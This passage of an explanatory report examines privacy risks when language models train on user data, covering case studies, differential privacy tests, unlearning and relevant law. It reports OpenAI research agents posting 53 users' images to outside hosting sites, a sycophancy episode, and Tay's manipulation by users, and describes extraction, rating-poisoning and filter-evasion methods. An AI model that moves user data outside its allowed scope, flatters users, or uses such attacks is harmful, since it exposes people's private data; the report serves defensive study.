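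The episode is much weaker evidence about attackers. The ratings came from large numbers of ordinary users, and the harm came from a preference that many shared. An attacker with a few hundred accounts would be trying to make the model favour something most people don't care about. The episode also didn't involve leaked text.

OpenAI could repair the damage in a day because it had kept the earlier weights and had made one large update. To remove only the influence of the ratings and keep the other improvements, it would have had to train again. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to test for sycophancy before each release.

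The company also said that a user's saved memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that the data included 53 images that people had put into ChatGPT. The agents had posted them to image-hosting sites as unlisted links, which anyone with the address can open.

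The leaked user images reached OpenAI's agents because the company collects data from consumer accounts to train and test its models. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removes account details, then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* adds that the agents moved the images while carrying out tasks and that no outside hacker was involved.

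The agents copied files from a stored dataset, so the leak would not have involved a model's weights even if OpenAI had already trained on the images. It is still a risk of training on users' data, because OpenAI made this copy to train and evaluate models. A company that only retrieves a user's files also stores them, but it doesn't need to gather files from many users into a dataset for researchers and their agents.

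If the support worker in the furniture shop had uploaded a photo of Dana's broken bookcase from a personal ChatGPT account, that photo could have joined such a dataset. A name filter might remove her name from the worker's message, but the delivery label in the picture, or her face in a mirror, would be harder to remove. Constantin repeats a Reuters account in which three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

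Removing the account details also meant that OpenAI could not tell the owners their images were online, because it could no longer link the images to accounts. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its technical approach and privacy policy prevented this. OpenAI declined to say how it had determined that users provided the images. Without account details, it would also be hard to find one person's images in the dataset if that person later asked for their deletion.

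An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026), says the users had authorised the use of their data, whereas Mills says they had not opted out. Mills' wording is more accurate, since OpenAI trains on consumer chats by default and many of these people may never have seen the opt-out setting.

OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them, only that this was before it tightened security in August. The 53 are those found "to date", and OpenAI expected its review to take months. By the time of the disclosure, it had removed most of the images with the hosting companies' help.

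### Iruda: real messages from a bank of replies

Scatter Lab ran Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist replies led South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to open an investigation in January 2021. In April the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the country's privacy law.

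Scatter Lab had got its data from two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's popular messaging app. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises what the regulator found. The company used the data in two ways:

- It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses.
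- It put about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database of replies, and programmed Iruda to answer by choosing one of them.

Iruda's replies were real people's private messages, taken word for word from the database. Training determined how the model chose among them. As long as the model could only choose messages, it could not write out any phone number it had memorised from the 9.3 billion messages outside the database.

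Iruda is a clear case of a product showing private messages to strangers, but a poor example of memorisation, because it worked like a retrieval system with no permission filter. Adding a filter could not have fixed it. Iruda's users had no right to read any of the messages, so a correct filter would have left the chatbot with no replies. Deleting the database would have stopped the exposure, but Scatter Lab would still have had a model trained on 600,000 people's conversations.

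The decision also covers a second exposure that is easy to mistake for a leak from the weights. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published AI models on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where the regulator found 1,431 KakaoTalk messages containing 22 first names, 34 places, and details of people's gender and relationships. The Future of Privacy Forum's wording could mean that the messages were inside the models. But Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports that the company posted the information "along with" the models, which suggests an ordinary file of sample data. Neither account describes anyone extracting the messages by querying a model.

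Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented because the apps' terms mentioned "new service development". The regulator decided that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from that phrase. The company had also failed to destroy the data of people who had left its apps, which would have been easier before training than after. The experts the regulator consulted disagreed about the case, and its chairman said the debate was more intense than ever.

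### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Some users began sending it racist and sexist messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

People often cite Tay as the first chatbot that its users corrupted by training it, and there is some basis for that. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on the chatbot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but PCWorld reported that the company didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that asking Tay to "repeat after me" made it both repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary.

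Three different mechanisms would fit what people saw:

- **Repetition.** Tay may have posted whatever a user told it to repeat and kept nothing. Many of the worst tweets came about this way.
- **A stored bank of phrases.** Tay may have saved what people wrote and reused it in later replies to others, much as Iruda did.
- **Updated weights.** Microsoft may have retrained the model on the day's conversations while it was running.

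Tay also made offensive statements that nobody had asked it to repeat. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". A model trained beforehand on internet text could have given that answer without learning anything from its users that day. It isn't publicly known whether the repeating feature was built in or learned, and these accounts don't confirm that Tay's weights changed during those 16 hours.

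People organised to corrupt Tay, a public chatbot, within hours and for no money, so Cursor and OpenAI should expect hostile users. The experiments with planted data and ratings are much better evidence that such users can change a model's weights, which Tay doesn't establish.

### Confirming that a private chat came from the weights

In none of these five cases was a production model confirmed to have reproduced one user's private chat for another user from its weights. Researchers have recovered credentials from real-world models and long passages of novels from commercial ones, but these probably came from public code and from books in the models' original training data.

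Confirming such a leak would be difficult even if it happened. Suppose the shop's assistant gives Marcus the number 555-0142. Someone would have to establish four things:

1. The number belongs to a real customer, and the model is unlikely to have guessed it.
2. Dana's message was in the training data.
3. Her message was not in the model's input when it answered, whether from a search, a saved memory, a cached answer or an earlier turn in the conversation.
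4. A version of the model trained without her message doesn't produce the number when given the same prompt.

The third check matters most in practice. Iruda's users saw strangers' private messages, and only an investigation with legal powers established publicly that the messages came from a database.

Marcus could ring the number, but he can't do the other three checks because he can't see the training data, the assistant's input or an earlier version of the weights. The shop could do all four if it had kept its training data, logs and old models. But it would first have to hear about the answer, and Marcus might not report it if he assumes that the assistant made the number up.

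A company that removes account details before training, as OpenAI does, might find a user's message in its dataset and still have no way to tell that user. A small number of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence of how often models repeat private chats.

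## Tests of the protections

A company that trains on its users' data can limit how much the model learns from each person (differential privacy), clean the data before training, filter the model's answers, or try to remove a record afterwards. Differential privacy stopped most of the extraction attacks that researchers tried, but the resulting models often performed much worse. Cleaning and filtering reduce leaks but don't end them, and retraining without a record is still the only dependable way to remove it from the weights.

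### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the shop could train one model on all its tickets (D) and another on the same tickets without Dana's message (D′). Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

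P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget forces the two probabilities closer together. δ is a small allowance for the limit to fail, often set at one in 100,000.

The definition also limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose Marcus thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop trained on Dana's message. Examining the model multiplies his odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε when δ = 0, so his confidence can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The same calculation for ε = 1.1 is on the blog *Ted is writing things*.

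| Budget ε | Odds grow by at most | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

In theory, a differential privacy budget (ε) of 8 rules out almost nothing. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* notes that budgets this loose still defeat many real attacks. The theoretical guarantee is weaker because the proof has to cover an attacker who can watch and tamper with every step of training, while an outside user sees only the finished model's answers.

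The usual training method limits and blurs each example's effect. For each example, the program computes the slopes g that ordinary training would use, shrinks them if their overall length |g| exceeds a limit C, and adds random noise to the total:

update = sum of g × min(1, C / |g|) + noise proportional to C

Thousands of complaints about late deliveries push the weights in the same direction, so what they have in common survives the noise. Dana's phone number mostly doesn't survive, because it appears in very few messages.

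### One message or one person

The definition above protects one record, but Dana may write to the shop five times. Each extra record multiplies the limit by another e^ε, so an ε of 1 per message becomes 5 for Dana, and the confidence Marcus could reach rises from 73% to over 99%. To protect Dana herself, the shop must treat all her messages as one unit and shrink their combined effect, which usually lowers accuracy further.

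The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help people judge claims of differential privacy. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary of the guidelines, a meaningful guarantee depends partly on the unit of protection. A company that advertises ε = 1 without saying whether the guarantee covers each message or each customer has told its customers very little.

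The same inequality limits poisoning. Suppose that without the wax company's ratings, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that tells customers the furniture wax never irritates skin. With a budget of 1 for each person, one account can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With a budget of 8, the limit is above 100%, so it has no effect. The budgets of fake accounts also add up, so 50 accounts with a budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 50. Differential privacy therefore protects much better against a hostile user with one account than against one with many.

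### Tests against extraction and membership inference

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, planted an invented secret code in a set of Wikipedia text, repeating it in about 92 of 36,718 examples. They fine-tuned two GPT-2 models, gave them the words before the code, generated 1,000 different endings and ranked the real code among them by the model's loss. Their score was

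exposure = log₂(1,000) − log₂(rank of the real code)

which is about 10 when the real code comes first and 0 when it comes last. Without protection, full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the maximum. Differential privacy cut exposure sharply even at ε = 50, a budget with no practical meaning as a guarantee.

In membership tests on the larger model, the AUC for full fine-tuning fell from 0.978 to about 0.58, and tighter privacy budgets made little further difference. At ε = 1 an attack could in theory reach 0.73, so the attacks used may have been weak.

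In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on text that was closer to a support desk's data. It contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker knew the text that came before each address or number. They also tested clipping, which shrinks the gradients, but without added noise it gives no formal privacy guarantee.

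| Model | Copies of the secret | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% extracted | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

With differential privacy, the attacker recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, and sampling ten answers for each secret did no better. The formal guarantee covers only a single copy of a secret. For 50 copies, a privacy budget of 5 becomes 250, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

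Google pretrained its VaultGemma model with differential privacy. This protected the pretraining text, but the model still leaked secrets added later by ordinary fine-tuning.

The protected models were much worse at their tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma-2's from 87% to 74%. VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

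Noor and colleagues also found that membership scores poorly predicted which secrets an attacker could extract, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.69. A company therefore can't reliably use a membership test to identify the few records that will leak.

Marek and colleagues tested whether the same budget protects all data equally. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with public training data, on text that resembled its original training data and on text that didn't. The table gives the average AUC of two attackers. The first trains a similar model on other data from the same source, and the second has only the original model for comparison.

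| Fine-tuning data | Attacker has | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original training data | A similar model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Like the original training data | The original model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Different from it | A similar model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Different from it | The original model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data resembling the original training data is at greater risk, which would include most customer emails. But the difference is small, and the AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1 are higher than the roughly 0.53 that such a tight privacy budget should allow. Part of each score probably comes from differences between the two sets of text, not from the model's training on one of them.

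Results on real records were less reassuring. When Szep and colleagues trained on hospital discharge summaries with differential privacy, the average number of names their attacker recovered fell from 46 to 27, and the quality score for the model's follow-up plans fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. When they trained on 2,553 pathology reports, a tenth as many documents, the task score fell from 0.86 to 0.55. Differential privacy didn't help for a model with eight billion weights, where the attacker recovered 50 names with it and 48 without it.

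Preference tuning did better on that larger model. Szep and colleagues trained it to prefer text with the personal details masked, and the number of names recovered fell to 3. The tuning may only hide the names, since chat training hid the text of novels in Llama without removing it.

Findings differ on how model size affects the loss of quality. Du, Liu and Cao found that the larger GPT-2 kept better quality under differential privacy, except with prefix tuning. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports good quality in small models and poor quality in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5.

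A test that prompts only with the original text can also miss a leak. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes secrets linked to a reserved trigger phrase during ordinary fine-tuning. The model output the secret at least 98% of the time when prompted with the trigger, and essentially never when prompted with the words that preceded the secret in its document. The study found no measurable memorisation after differentially private fine-tuning with privacy budgets from 0.05 to 16.

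### Google's phone keyboard

Google trains the models behind Gboard, its phone keyboard, on what people type. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explain that the typed text stays on each phone, an approach called federated learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how they added a formal guarantee:

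1. The server sends the current model to phones that are charging and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own typing and shrinks the resulting change in the weights to a fixed length.
3. The server adds up the changes from at least 6,500 phones, adds noise and updates the model.
4. A timer keeps each phone from taking part again for two to six days.

The guarantee covers everything typed on one device, which is much stronger than protecting a single message but weaker for someone with two phones. The budgets for the models that re-rank suggested words ranged from 5.1 to 9.6. By the formula above, even the lowest allows an attacker over 99% confidence, so the protection in practice also depends on how much the attacker can see.

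Differential privacy did little harm to quality. In live tests on US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, models trained with it predicted the next word 0.1 to 0.4% more accurately than earlier neural networks trained without it. Google then required differential privacy for all new neural language models in Gboard.

A small company couldn't easily copy Gboard's approach. Gboard's models have at most about 6.4 million weights, and Google trained each on a pool of roughly 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. The model trained on the smallest pool, in Portugal, had the weakest privacy guarantee of the next-word models. If the furniture shop had 20,000 customers, a single training step at Gboard's scale would use data from a third of them.

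### Cheaper measures

The simplest measure is to train less. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models memorised more when trained for longer, at higher learning rates or on fewer examples. Stopping training when the error on held-out text was lowest removed much of the memorisation. Stopping early helped least with details like Dana's phone number, because the held-out error depends mostly on ordinary sentences and can keep falling while the model memorises her number.

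They propose a penalty aimed at such details. The company splits its data in half and trains a reference model on one half. It then trains the real model on the other half, adding this penalty for each token:

penalty = w × max(0, log p(real model) − log p(reference model) − threshold)

Both halves of the data contain apologies for late deliveries, so both models learn them and the penalty stays near zero. Only one half contains Dana's number, so the penalty grows as the real model learns it. In tests, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality, whereas differential privacy removed most of the gains from fine-tuning.

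Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't offer a guarantee, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the penalty. The data also has to be split by customer, because if two of Dana's messages landed in different halves, both models would learn her number and the penalty would miss it.

Removing names and numbers before training is the obvious protection for a support desk, but finding them all is difficult. The models in Noor and colleagues' study learned to list the personal details in a passage with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 (1.0 is perfect), but they had trained on 35,000 labelled examples of the same kind of text. If a detector missed the number in 1% of 100,000 tickets, the model would still train on 1,000 tickets with the number in them. Names are harder to find than phone numbers because they follow no fixed pattern, so Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model and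 manual checks.

Removing duplicates should help too, because extraction rose steeply with repetition. In one check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets, repeated different numbers of times. The attacker recovered none of the secrets that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times and 90% of those that appeared ten times. But a program that removes identical messages would keep five different complaints from Dana, each signed with the same phone number, so the shop would have to limit how often the number appears. Even that might not be enough, since in the experiment on phone numbers in Enron emails, at least a third of the numbers that appeared only once leaked.

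The shop already knows its customers' numbers, so an output filter can block any answer containing one that doesn't belong to the person asking. Marcus could get around a filter that looks for exact matches by asking for the digits as words or in reverse. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) tests a method that smooths the model's token probabilities as it writes. This reduced the extraction of planted secrets and personal data with little loss of accuracy, except at the strongest setting. Neither method protects against someone who has a copy of the weights.

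Capping each user's influence works in Gboard, where no phone took part in training more than eight times. There is less evidence that a cap works for ratings. With a cap of five per account, the wax company would need 40 accounts to submit the 200 ratings used in *LLM Hypnosis*, which is only a minor obstacle. Screening the text of rated answers would catch little, because the model wrote them. The shop would do better to look for groups of new accounts that all rate answers to the same question.

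### Removing a record

In a retrieval system, the shop can delete Dana's ticket and its stored copies, rebuild the index, and then search for her number to check that nothing is left.

The shop can remove Dana's message from the weights by going back to the model from before fine-tuning and training again without it. This works because the new weights are never trained on the message. Retraining a small adapter may take only hours, so the shop could collect deletion requests and retrain every month. It must have kept the original model and the rest of the training data, and be able to find Dana's messages, which is harder if it removed her name. It must also replace every later model that started from the old weights. Retraining a large general model for one person would be far too expensive, so chatbot providers usually promise only to leave the data out of future runs.

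Unlearning tries to avoid that cost. The simplest kind runs training backwards on the data to forget, moving each weight in the direction that raises the error on Dana's message:

new w = w + η × (the slope of the error on her message with respect to w)

Other methods train the model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer, or disturb its internal representation of the subject. Most also train the model on data it should retain, so that it doesn't lose other skills.

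Unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt, without access to the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless data that doesn't include it. Ideally, a model retrained without the content has nothing to recover. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten data.

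This matters most for a company that keeps training on data from live use. The shop could make its model unlearn Dana's message in March, then bring her number back by fine-tuning on April's complaints about late bookcases, without anyone attacking the model.

Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that most methods mainly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and that later training easily reverses these changes. Changing the minor directions made their models more resistant. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that removed facts on five topics. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

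*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) has the most useful comparison, because it measures unlearned models against a model that never trained on the forgotten data. The researchers made a model unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then trained it again on a tenth of the removed data. One version of their method stayed close to the never-trained model throughout. But a strong attack can still undo strong methods. In *BLADE* (2026), training unlearned models on the forgotten data itself weakened both the paper's own method and a leading rival.

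Tests like these can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that they assume the model can't work out the forgotten facts from the data it kept, and that the tester knows the format used for unlearning. If the tester uses the wrong format, relearning tends to take more examples, so the model can look safer than it is.

Resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the data was removed either. The attack by Li and colleagues barely increased extraction from unlearned models. But before the attack, the moderately unlearned model already revealed 71 of the 100 email addresses and the more strongly unlearned model revealed 32, compared with 13 for a model that had never trained on them.

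The shop could check that unlearning worked by comparing the result with a model retrained without Dana's message, but then it could just use the retrained model. It would be more practical to make that comparison once, on a sample of records, before relying on the method for real requests.

### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and a company normally has one month to respond. Whether this right applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed that question in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024.

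The board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, considering all the means someone might reasonably use, that anyone could extract the training data of identifiable people from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. A company must document this, for example with the results of extraction and membership tests. The opinion sets no maximum ε or leak rate. A model that leaked a third of the customers' phone numbers in its training data would clearly fail, but one that leaked nothing under weak attacks would be harder to judge.

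Regulators can fine a company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, or order it to delete the data or the model. If the company later made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach would not by itself make using the model unlawful.

An amendment to California's privacy law, in effect since 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. This test also depends on what the model can output, regardless of the form the data takes in the weights.

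Courts have begun to rule on training as well. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, accepting that it could rely on its legitimate interest. In November 2025 courts in two copyright cases reached different conclusions about what weights contain. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights didn't store the images it had trained on. A week later, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because they had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. These rulings don't settle what a company must do about Dana's phone number, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the European regulators' test.

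The US has no general federal right to deletion, but the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies that misused data to destroy models built from it. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent.
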